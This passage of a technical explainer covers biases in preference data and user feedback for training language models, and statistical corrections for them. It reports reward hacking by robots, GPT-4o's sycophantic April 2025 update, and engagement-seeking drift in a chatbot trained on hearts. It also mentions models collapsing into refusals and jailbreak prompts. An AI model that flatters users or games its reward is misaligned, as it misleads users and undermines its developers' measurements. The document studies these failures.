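The formula follows from plotting each pair as a point, with the gap in truthfulness on one axis and the gap in instruction-following on the other. After a change of axes that removes the correlation, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The disagreeing pairs fill two wedges, each with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(correlation), out of a full circle of 2π. At a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of the 15,000 training pairs fall in these wedges, compared with 7,500 at zero.

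More data can in principle fix this shortage, unlike the total absence in the brevity example. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore call the drop in accuracy a statistical problem, not a failure of identification. But at a correlation of 0.9, a developer would need about 52,000 comparisons to collect 7,500 disagreeing ones, which is one reason to choose comparisons by optimal design instead of using whichever ones happen to arise.

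A correlation of 0.9 is extreme, but the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. The closest condition in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.6, scored 4.8 points lower on disagreeing pairs than the condition with no correlation.

Correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns, which is already 4.8 points at zero correlation. Disagreeing pairs are probably harder because their rewards are closer together. A response that leads by two points on both qualities has a reward advantage of 2, but if it leads by two on one and trails by two on the other, the rewards differ by only 1. The growth in the gap, from 4.8 points to 9.8, is a better measure of correlation's effect.

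The experiment also used scores from GPT-4 instead of human judgements. If GPT-4 tends to raise every score for a response it rates highly, the figure of 0.63 overstates how closely the two qualities are related. The reward models were small networks on top of a frozen Llama-3-8B, and they got fewer than 70% of familiar pairs right. A stronger reward model might need less evidence to separate the two qualities.

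### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

An earlier study of robot control showed this failure more vividly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained robots to maximise the learned reward.

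| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded movement brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In the recorded movements, this was almost the same as favouring closeness. But a robot that keeps reducing the signed distance moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This behaviour scored higher than proper feeding under the learned reward (277 against 124) but lower under the true reward (−27 against 129).

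The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test movements came from the same source as the training movements and so had the same gap. Only optimisation took the robot to places where the signed distance differs from the real distance. The tasks have a few dozen numerical inputs at most and the labels are synthetic, so the success rates are weak evidence about chatbots. But the danger of testing a reward model only on the kind of data it was trained on applies directly to chatbots.

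More data of the same kind may not help much either. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), another study of robot tasks, tested training sets of 200 to 2,000 comparisons. Standard reward models soon stopped improving. The researchers attributed this to extra samples reinforcing the models' reliance on misleading features. A model that also learned from stated reasons for the choices kept improving with more data.

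### Asking one model for four different answers

With chatbots, the gaps often come from the model that writes the candidate answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study behind the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, even a perfectly representative panel of raters can't reveal this difference in preferences.

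To find out how common such gaps are, the Meta team first surveyed 15,000 people through the polling firm YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60 and chose among four responses to each. One response was the usual output of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The team selected the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

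The analysis uses two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People within each country differed widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell at the secular-rational and self-expression ends, in a region that contained only 41% of the people's scores.

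That figure understates the models' popularity. The main analysis leaves out every vote for the usual Llama response, which won 61% of the choices in the United States and 35% in India, when four equally popular options would get 25% each. It excludes these votes because the usual response tends to have the same values as one of the selected responses, so including it would put two candidates at one end of the scale. The case for wider choice rests on the many people who picked something else, and a dataset without alternatives would not show how many there were.

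The team next checked how often a set of four responses, the most people usually see in this kind of work, included at least one with a given value. With ordinary sampling, the average across models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

Ordinary sampling draws each response independently, so a small sample usually misses rare answers. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer on each try, four tries have a 15% chance of including at least one, and it takes 23 tries to reach 60%. Adding more models helps little if they all have the same low chance.

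Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. But different words can express the same values, and the study found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed. When the team sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of one, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly found that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gave overly uniform answers in assigned personas even at high temperatures.

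The Meta team's solution was to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", all in a single output. Each response depends on the earlier ones, so one secular reply makes another less likely. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling. For the procrastinator, GPT-4o's replies now included an offer to talk through the task and, in a separate reply, a remark that life isn't all about productivity. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

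### What the wider choice did for training

The team then tested whether these differences affect what a model can learn. It took the prompts from PRISM and varied the source of the candidate responses. GPT-4o simulated a rater with a fixed taste, such as always preferring the more traditional response. The team tried to teach a model that taste with four methods: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, prompt steering and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Prompt steering shows the model ten of the rater's past choices without changing its weights. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt, then reinforces those that score above the group's average.

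The table shows results for the larger of two Llama models and a preference for traditional values. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the adapted model's answer as more traditional than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Method | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Deliberately different responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
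| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The middle column uses PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models but provided much less to learn from than the responses of one model instructed to make them differ. Across both Llama models, all four methods and all four values, the deliberately different responses gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was prompt steering towards survival values with the smaller model.

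Much of this is due to ties. When all four candidates express the same values, the judge has no reason to prefer one. The team's procedure then picks a winner arbitrarily, so the label contains no preference for any training method to learn.

GPT-4o labelled the training data and graded the results. On 120 comparisons the team labelled by hand, its accuracy was 86% for the traditional scale and 78% for the survival scale. Using the same judge for both is reasonable for comparing the datasets, because the test is whether training can reproduce GPT-4o's judgments, including its errors. The results don't show that people with traditional values would prefer the adapted models, since no such people rated them.

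A further problem with the GRPO results is that the team often held models trained on independent responses closer to the starting model than the others, which also limits how much they could learn. The team did this because some of these models collapsed into refusing requests. Direct preference optimisation used the same setting for all three datasets and shows an even larger improvement, so the main finding does not depend on GRPO.

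The evidence that ordinary sampling leaves gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence that this instruction fills them, and the team agrees. It tested the instruction only on the two scales of values, and asking for diverse values won't necessarily produce an answer that is both concise and complete. A traditional answer may also be longer or warmer than the other answers, and separating these features would require pairs of responses edited to differ in only one of them.

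In the released Community Alignment dataset, which uses the new sampling method, human annotators choose among three deliberately different responses and one ordinary one in the first turn of each conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether people in this and two other datasets favour responses that agree with the user. Overlap matters here because, if users are mostly right, labels that reward correct answers will also reward agreement, and a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong.

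In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

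The contrast cannot be attributed to the sampling method alone, because the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and instructions. Part of it comes from ties. The two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment's comparisons, against 40% in HH-RLHF, so asking for diverse values evidently did not produce much variety in how far the responses agreed with the user. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable response won about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other datasets.

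## Which users leave feedback and on which answers

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, and those who do are not a random sample. Selection bias is the distortion that results when some people give feedback more often than others, or when some responses receive it more often. This distortion can be severe even if every vote is honest.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 600 of them satisfy the people who asked. Satisfied users vote 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The log then holds 12 approvals and 40 complaints, an approval rate of 23% when the true rate is 60%. As with confounding, a longer log would not help. The error depends on how the two voting rates compare:

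odds of approval in the log = true odds × (voting rate of satisfied users / voting rate of dissatisfied users)

In the example, that is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, or three approvals for every ten complaints.

Confounding comes from who asks which question. Selection bias would remain even if the company assigned answers to users at random, because users would still choose whether to vote. Labelling noise, such as careless clicking, does less damage. If one voter in ten, chosen at random, pressed the wrong button, a true approval rate of 60% would be recorded as 58%. Such random errors move a rate towards one half but not past it, whereas selection in the example turns a majority into a minority.

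A biased log can still rank two models correctly. If a new version satisfies 700 users in 1,000 and voting habits stay the same, it collects 14 approvals and 30 complaints. Approvals make up 32% of its votes, compared with 23% for the old version, which satisfied fewer users.

The ranking can fail when voting habits depend on the kind of answer. Suppose factual answers satisfy 80% of readers and chatty ones 60%. Dissatisfied readers vote 10% of the time for either kind, but satisfied readers vote 4% of the time after a chatty answer and only 1% after a factual one. For every 1,000 answers of each kind, the factual style gets 8 approvals and 20 complaints (29% approval), and the chatty style gets 24 approvals and 40 complaints (38% approval). A reward model fitted to these votes would score the chatty style higher, although it satisfies fewer people. The fourfold difference in how often satisfied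 readers vote adds log 4, about 1.4, to the reward of a chatty answer. With β at 0.25, that error alone would multiply the odds of a chatty answer by 256.

### How few people vote

The usual estimate is that 1–3% of users ever give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites *DRIFT* for it. The figure originally comes from a 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a software vendor, so it is a rough guide at best. Meta reports from its own records that about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages receive a heart. The two figures are compatible because the first counts users and the second counts messages. A user who receives 20 messages, each with a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, has about a 2% chance of leaving at least one.

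At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often on the last message of the chat. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised refusals that the company wanted to keep. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on its safety reward model instead.

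### Silence, copying and follow-up questions

With so few votes, a developer may turn to implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that suggests an opinion the user never stated. Copying an answer is one example. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the joint result of two hidden facts:

copied = satisfied × inclined to act

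The log shows a copy only when the user liked the answer and had a reason to copy it. The other three combinations of these two binary factors look identical, so a user who didn't copy an answer may have been disappointed, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. The paper contrasts factual questions, whose answers people paste into documents, with open-ended conversation, where people rarely copy anything even when they are pleased.

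Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of answers satisfy users in both settings, and that satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but 2% of the conversational ones. Then 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 60% of the uncopied conversational ones satisfied users. A developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would calculate success rates of 30% for factual answers and 1.2% for conversational ones, and might conclude that the model was very bad at conversation. Statistical corrections try to estimate users' inclination to act, or propensity, and adjust for it. The paper's experiments simulate copying on datasets that already have labels, so they provide little evidence of how often real users copy.

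A follow-up question may mean that the first answer was unclear, or that it interested the user enough to ask more. Users give a thumbs-up deliberately, but they may be approving of the tone without having checked the facts.

Han and colleagues examined how several signals related to whether new users were still active in the second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day. Even so, enthusiastic people may both click more and come back more, regardless of answer quality.

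### What users write next

Users also reveal their opinion of an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this in two public collections. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs.

The team labelled 109 conversations by hand, 34 of them from WildChat. In the WildChat conversations, feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second user messages and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a complaint about an error. But all 34 conversations continued to a second user message, so the count leaves out anyone who got a good first answer and left.

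Praise was rare in both collections. The prompts that led to it were on average the best written in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS. Many of these LMSYS prompts were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers to jailbreaks.

These larger comparisons, with 1,000 prompts in each group, used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The resulting dataset therefore reflects both which users commented and which comments GPT-4o-mini detected.

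Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training material. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts from the logs, and the team trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

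| Conversations used | Basis for the new answer | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prompt only | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| With complaints | Prompt only | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| With complaints | Prompt and complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The top two rows differ only in which conversations the team used. Choosing the ones with complaints did not help on the harder requests, which is surprising if complaints mark where a model most needs to improve. Using the content of the complaints raised both models' scores on the short questions but lowered them on the harder requests. With LMSYS data, using the content helped only Vicuna on the short questions and again hurt both models on the harder requests.

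The team suggests that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. However, GPT-4 did the grading, and the people who had complained never saw the new answers.

In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues used 88,920 WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had inferred whether users were satisfied. It classed 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. Counting only those two groups would put satisfaction at about 30%, but the paper argues that satisfied users rarely say so.

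The team treated each disliked answer as the rejected response and a new answer from the model being trained as the preferred one. WildBench scores rose by 3.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. No user judged the new answers, so the team assumed that they were usually better. The gain may not depend on real complaints, because scores also rose, by 2.3 and 4.2 points respectively, when the team applied the procedure to UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4.

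### Different complaints call for different changes

One likely reason for these mixed results is that a single message can contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and ask how each part relates to the original request. If the user corrects a factual error, every good answer to that request should include the correction, so the model should change its default behaviour. If the user asks for an analogy with a kitchen, the analogy is one good option among many. If the user then asks for an unrelated poem, the model can learn nothing from that request about its previous answer.

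Qwen3-8B sorted the feedback from 15,000 real examples in this way. It classed 19% of the parts as necessary corrections, the only kind that supported a change for everybody. It classed another 43% as optional refinements and 38% as giving no usable direction.

The researchers trained one add-on module on the corrections and another on the refinements. With a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the full system scored 69.7% on an instruction-following test. Sending both kinds of feedback through one module reduced the score to 67.6%. The score fell to 57.6% when the second module was trained without examples of answers that needed no change. A developer who trains only on complaints could have the same problem, since complaints contain few such examples.

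The study also gives a reason to be cautious about experiments with simulated users. An automated judge checked whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear enough to diagnose and fix a problem. Simulated feedback passed in 97% of tasks and real feedback in 50%. The gap was almost as wide after the researchers matched the two sets by task type.

### Mouse movements and gaze

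Reading behaviour is an attractive signal because people produce it without deciding to give feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues collected 1,336 interactions from 59 paid workers, who asked language models about Wikipedia topics. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and, through a webcam, where the worker was looking. Workers had to rate each answer before asking the next question, so the researchers could compare the behaviour with a full set of ratings.

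In 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Workers tended to read further into the answer they preferred. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements partly using the same comparisons they later tested on. Without that step, accuracy was 61%.

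Mouse movements were more informative than gaze, partly because workers had to scroll through long answers. They may be much less informative for short answers or on a phone. The workers also had to ask at least three questions and stay for 90 seconds, while an ordinary user can close the window. A company would still need stated preferences from some users to learn what the movements mean, so it would still matter which users agree to provide them.

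### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the model's sycophancy.

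In testing, a small group of users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user results. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so they were a poor way to find a fault in that signal.

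The episode cannot show how much harm the thumbs data did, because the update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a test of the thumbs data alone. Even if such a test showed that the data increased sycophancy, it would not establish selection bias, because the users who never vote might have enjoyed the flattery too.

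The three chatbots in Meta's experiment differed only in the weight that training gave to hearts. The version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score was 4% lower. The version with the heaviest weight received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the heaviest, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

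Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they were already common. One would expect this if the habits of a few voters had shaped a model that everyone uses. But Han and colleagues did not measure what users who don't vote thought of the change. Doing so would require asking randomly chosen users for ratings.

### What logs do well

Ordinary use also helped expose the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. A biased sample of complaints can be enough to find a fault, because that requires examples of the fault rather than an accurate estimate of how many users are unhappy.

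Users also bring tasks that a developer might never think to test, and they use the results. A hired annotator may judge a piece of code by reading it, while the user who asked for it will probably run it. If the code fails, the user's complaint provides information that the annotator didn't have.

A widely used product can also collect feedback on a large scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If 1% of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive five million ratings a week, about thirty times the number of comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. A fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would appear about 50 times in those ratings, even if users were no more likely to rate a faulty answer than a good one. It would appear once or twice in a dataset the size of Anthropic's.

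Collecting more volunteered votes helps much less with estimating how satisfied people are. In the example of the 1,000 answers, replies from 100 randomly chosen users would usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of the true 60%, while five million volunteered votes would give an estimate of 23%.

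## Correcting logged feedback with statistics

A developer who cannot run a new experiment can still try to correct the log. The usual method is inverse propensity weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. It gives extra weight to the kinds of feedback that the log under-represents. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires the probability that each piece of feedback would appear in the log, which can be harder to obtain than the feedback.

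### Dividing each vote by its probability

In the earlier thumbs example, 1,000 answers drew 12 approvals and 40 complaints. Satisfied users voted 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. Inverse propensity weighting divides each count by the matching rate:

12 / 0.02 = 600 satisfied users, and 40 / 0.10 = 400 dissatisfied users

Each approval represents 50 satisfied users, and each complaint represents 10 dissatisfied users. Weighting the votes this way gives the true satisfaction rate of 60%, compared with 23% from the raw votes. The correction works on average because a user who votes with probability e, and is counted 1/e times after voting, adds an average of e × 1/e = 1 to the total.

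The catch is that the two voting rates came from the example and not from the log. To calculate the voting rate among satisfied users, a developer has to know how many users were satisfied, which is the number the method is supposed to find. The log holds 12 approvals, 40 complaints and 948 silences, and each of these explanations fits it perfectly:

| Satisfied users in 1,000 | Voting rate if satisfied | Voting rate if dissatisfied |
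|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 600 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 900 | 1.3% | 40.0% |

With no outside information, the developer knows only that between 12 and 960 users were satisfied.

The log supplies the voting rates if voting depends only on things it records. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are factual and satisfy 80% of readers, and half are chatty and satisfy 40%. Readers vote on 10% of factual answers and 2% of chatty ones, whether or not they are satisfied. The log then holds 50 votes on factual answers, 40 of them approvals, and 10 votes on chatty answers, 4 of them approvals. Raw approval is 73%, but the true rate is 60%. Because the log also includes unrated answers, the developer can calculate both voting rates. Dividing each type's approvals by its voting rate gives 40 / 0.10 + 4 / 0.02 = 600 satisfied readers, which is the correct total.

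Real cases probably fall between these two examples, with recorded facts explaining part of the selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures how much weighting helped in a case where the researchers knew the true rate. It studies tests of whether a model's written reasoning drives its answers, rather than user feedback. Across all problems, 50.7% of cases passed the test, compared with about 58% among problems the model had solved correctly. The researchers weighted the correctly solved problems by how likely the model was to solve a problem with that number of steps. This lowered the estimate to 56.4%, or 55.5% with a more flexible version, which removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. Extreme weights did not cause the shortfall, since no problem counted more than four times. The number of steps probably captured only part of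 what connects solving a problem to passing the test.

### Two chances to be right

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts how satisfied a user would be with any answer, including answers that nobody rated. The estimate starts from these predictions and uses the weighted votes to correct them:

estimate = average of [ĝ(x) + (R / ê(x)) × (Y − ĝ(x))]

Here ĝ(x) is the predicted satisfaction with answer x, ê(x) is the estimated voting rate, R is 1 if the user voted and 0 otherwise, and Y is the vote, 1 for approval and 0 for complaint.

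In the example of factual and chatty answers, suppose the model wrongly predicts 70% satisfaction for both, or 700 satisfied users in total. For factual answers, it predicted 35 approvals among the 50 votes, but there were 40, so the correction is 5 / 0.10 = 50. For chatty answers, it predicted 7 approvals, but there were 4, so the correction is −3 / 0.02 = −150. The corrected total is 700 + 50 − 150 = 600, which is the true number of satisfied users.

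Suppose instead that the predictions are right, at 80% and 40%, and the voting rates are wrong. The predictions alone give 600, and the votes match them exactly, so the corrections are zero whatever the weights. This is what statisticians mean when they say that either model may be wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, predicting 70% for everything and assuming that everyone votes 6% of the time gives 733, no better than the raw approval rate.

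Both models can fail for the same reason. In the original thumbs example, satisfaction affects who votes. A prediction model fitted to the votes estimates that 23% of users are satisfied, because that is the rate among voters. A voting model fitted to the log gives the same 5.2% voting rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users. The doubly robust estimate combines these two wrong models and is also 23%.

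### Known probabilities and long answers

One kind of propensity is easier to obtain. A language model assigns a probability to every response it writes, so a company that stores these numbers knows how likely each response was to appear. It can then use old ratings to estimate how well a new model would do. Each rating gets the weight

w = probability of the response under the new model / probability under the old model

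If the old model writes in jargon 50% of the time and the new one would 80% of the time, each rating of a jargon answer gets a weight of 1.6 and each rating of a plain answer gets a weight of 0.4.

The weights vary more as answers get longer, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. For example, both models might choose between two options at each word, with the old model giving each option a 50% chance and the new model giving them 60% and 40%. Each word then multiplies the weight by either 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per word. It reaches 2.2 after 20 words and about 2,550 after 200. At 200 words, 100,000 ratings are roughly as informative as 39 ratings of the new model's own answers, because most of the old answers have weights near zero and a few have weights in the hundreds.

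Capping the largest weights reduces this variance but brings back some of the bias. Doubly robust estimation also helps only in part, as a formula from Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, makes clear. With n independent ratings, the variance of the weighted average is

(1/n) × {average of [w² × variance of ratings of the same text] + variance of [w × g(x)]}

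where g(x) is the average rating that text x would get from everyone. A good prediction model shrinks the second part, because only its errors remain there. It leaves the first part untouched. People disagree about the same text, and the squared weights magnify that disagreement however good the predictions are.

Lin and colleagues built a training method, causal preference optimisation, on these estimators. It adjusts a language model to raise the weighted average rating of its texts. The simple version uses weighting alone, and the doubly robust version adds a prediction model. The method assumes overlap and random assignment of texts to readers with known probabilities. Without such randomisation, the doubly robust version is still unbiased if the prediction model accounts for every confounder, but Lin and colleagues concede that developers rarely know them all, especially for text.

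The paper also points out that ordinary reward-model training corresponds to using the prediction model alone. A developer who trains that way on a log needs that model to be right, whereas the combined method needs only one of its two models to be right.

The team tested the method with Llama 2 on two sets of texts. One consisted of social media comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The other came from an experiment in which people read passages about the Hong Kong protests and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On the comments, the doubly robust version significantly beat both training on predictions alone and imitating the dataset. On the Hong Kong texts, simple weighting beat both baselines and also did better than the doubly robust version. The Hong Kong ratings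 were hard to predict, and a poor prediction model can add more noise than it removes.

To simulate severe confounding, the researchers reversed every Hong Kong rating, so that 60 became −60, and trained the prediction model on the reversed data. Relying on predictions alone then produced significantly worse texts, but the doubly robust method's texts did not get worse. The weighting half of that method still used the real ratings from the randomised experiment, so the result supports adding a log to an experiment but does not show that a log is enough on its own.

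The test has other weaknesses. The team knew the true assignment probabilities but used a language model's estimates because they worked better, so the proof of unbiasedness does not strictly apply to the method the team tested. GPT-4 also agreed little with human judges, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the humans agreed with each other even less, at 0.17.

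### Comparing models without asking anyone again

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) applied weighting to a narrower task in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. They asked whether people's rankings of one model's responses could show how well another model would do. They measured a model's success by how often people would rank the first response in its list as the best.

The team compared several estimators. The direct method fits a reward model to the rankings and uses its predictions. Plain weighting weights each ordered list of responses by how likely the two models are to produce it, and the doubly robust version combines both methods. The team's main improvement was to weight unordered sets instead of lists, assuming that the order in which people see the responses does not affect their preferences. Choosing three responses from seven gives 210 ordered lists but only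 35 sets, so each set is more probable and the weights vary less. If people rank all seven, there are 5,040 lists but only one set, so every weight is 1.

The team tried this on 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt. It treated Phi-3 as the old model and gradually moved the new model from Phi-3 towards Llama 3. Plain weighting was the least accurate method at every list length. The set-based version was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses. For pairs, the direct method did well, because the best two responses were nearly tied on most prompts and a constant guess of 50% was hard to beat.

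Estimation is easier in this setting than with a real log, because the researchers limited each model to the same seven responses and rescaled its probabilities to add up to one, whereas a chatbot can write any text. They also trained on their estimators in small synthetic problems, but ordinary direct preference optimisation was always among the best methods there, so better estimates did not clearly improve training.

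Both 2024 papers rely on knowing how the texts were chosen to be shown. In 2025, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used similar weights to refit a reward model as the language model moves away from its starting point. In 2026, researchers turned to the harder problem in the thumbs example, where users decide whether to respond and nobody knows how likely they are to do so.

### Estimating who would have responded

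*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two faults of voluntary feedback. Users sometimes click the wrong button, and they respond more often to answers they feel strongly about. For the first fault, the method models how errors arise and adjusts the training penalty to compensate. In the earlier example, where one voter in ten presses the wrong button, the recorded 58% is corrected to (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 60%. For the second fault, the method estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response and weights each example by the inverse of that probability.

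The researchers tested reward models on three public datasets. Their average absolute errors were 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answers labelled for safety. Language models trained with these rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how models handle harmful requests.

A propensity that depends only on the response can correct for some responses attracting more votes than others, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same response voting at different rates. If the 1,000 answers in the thumbs example were all copies of one response, its propensity would be 5.2%. Dividing the 52 votes by 5.2% gives 231 approvals and 769 complaints, which is still 23% approval. The error correction has a similar limitation, because someone must know or assume how often users press the wrong button.

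*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) handles unreliable labels by having a language model judge whether each comparison is likely to reflect a cognitive bias. Training then treats the suspect choices as closer to random. For example, a reward gap of 1 might predict a 55% chance that the higher-scoring response wins a suspect comparison, instead of the usual 73%, so the label changes the scores less. This only helps if the judge can recognise the biases that matter, and it doesn't recover the missing feedback of people who never voted.

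### Four groups behind one missing copy

Some of the researchers behind *CausalRM* also worked on implicit feedback, such as copying an answer. Wang and colleagues borrow an idea called principal stratification, which sorts people by traits that the data do not directly show. Here the traits are the two hidden facts behind a copy, and they produce four groups:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
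|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Did not like it | No copy | No copy |

A copy reveals the user's group. For every other answer, the method assigns a probability to each of the remaining three groups. If its current estimates match the earlier example, where 60% of factual answers satisfied users and satisfied users copied half of them, an uncopied factual answer has a 43% chance of being one the user liked. Training therefore counts it as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates the estimates of how often users like answers and how often they act, and repeats the process.

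The researchers simulated the copying in three datasets with known labels and checked how well each method recovered the labels on untouched test data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
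| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| Four groups | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

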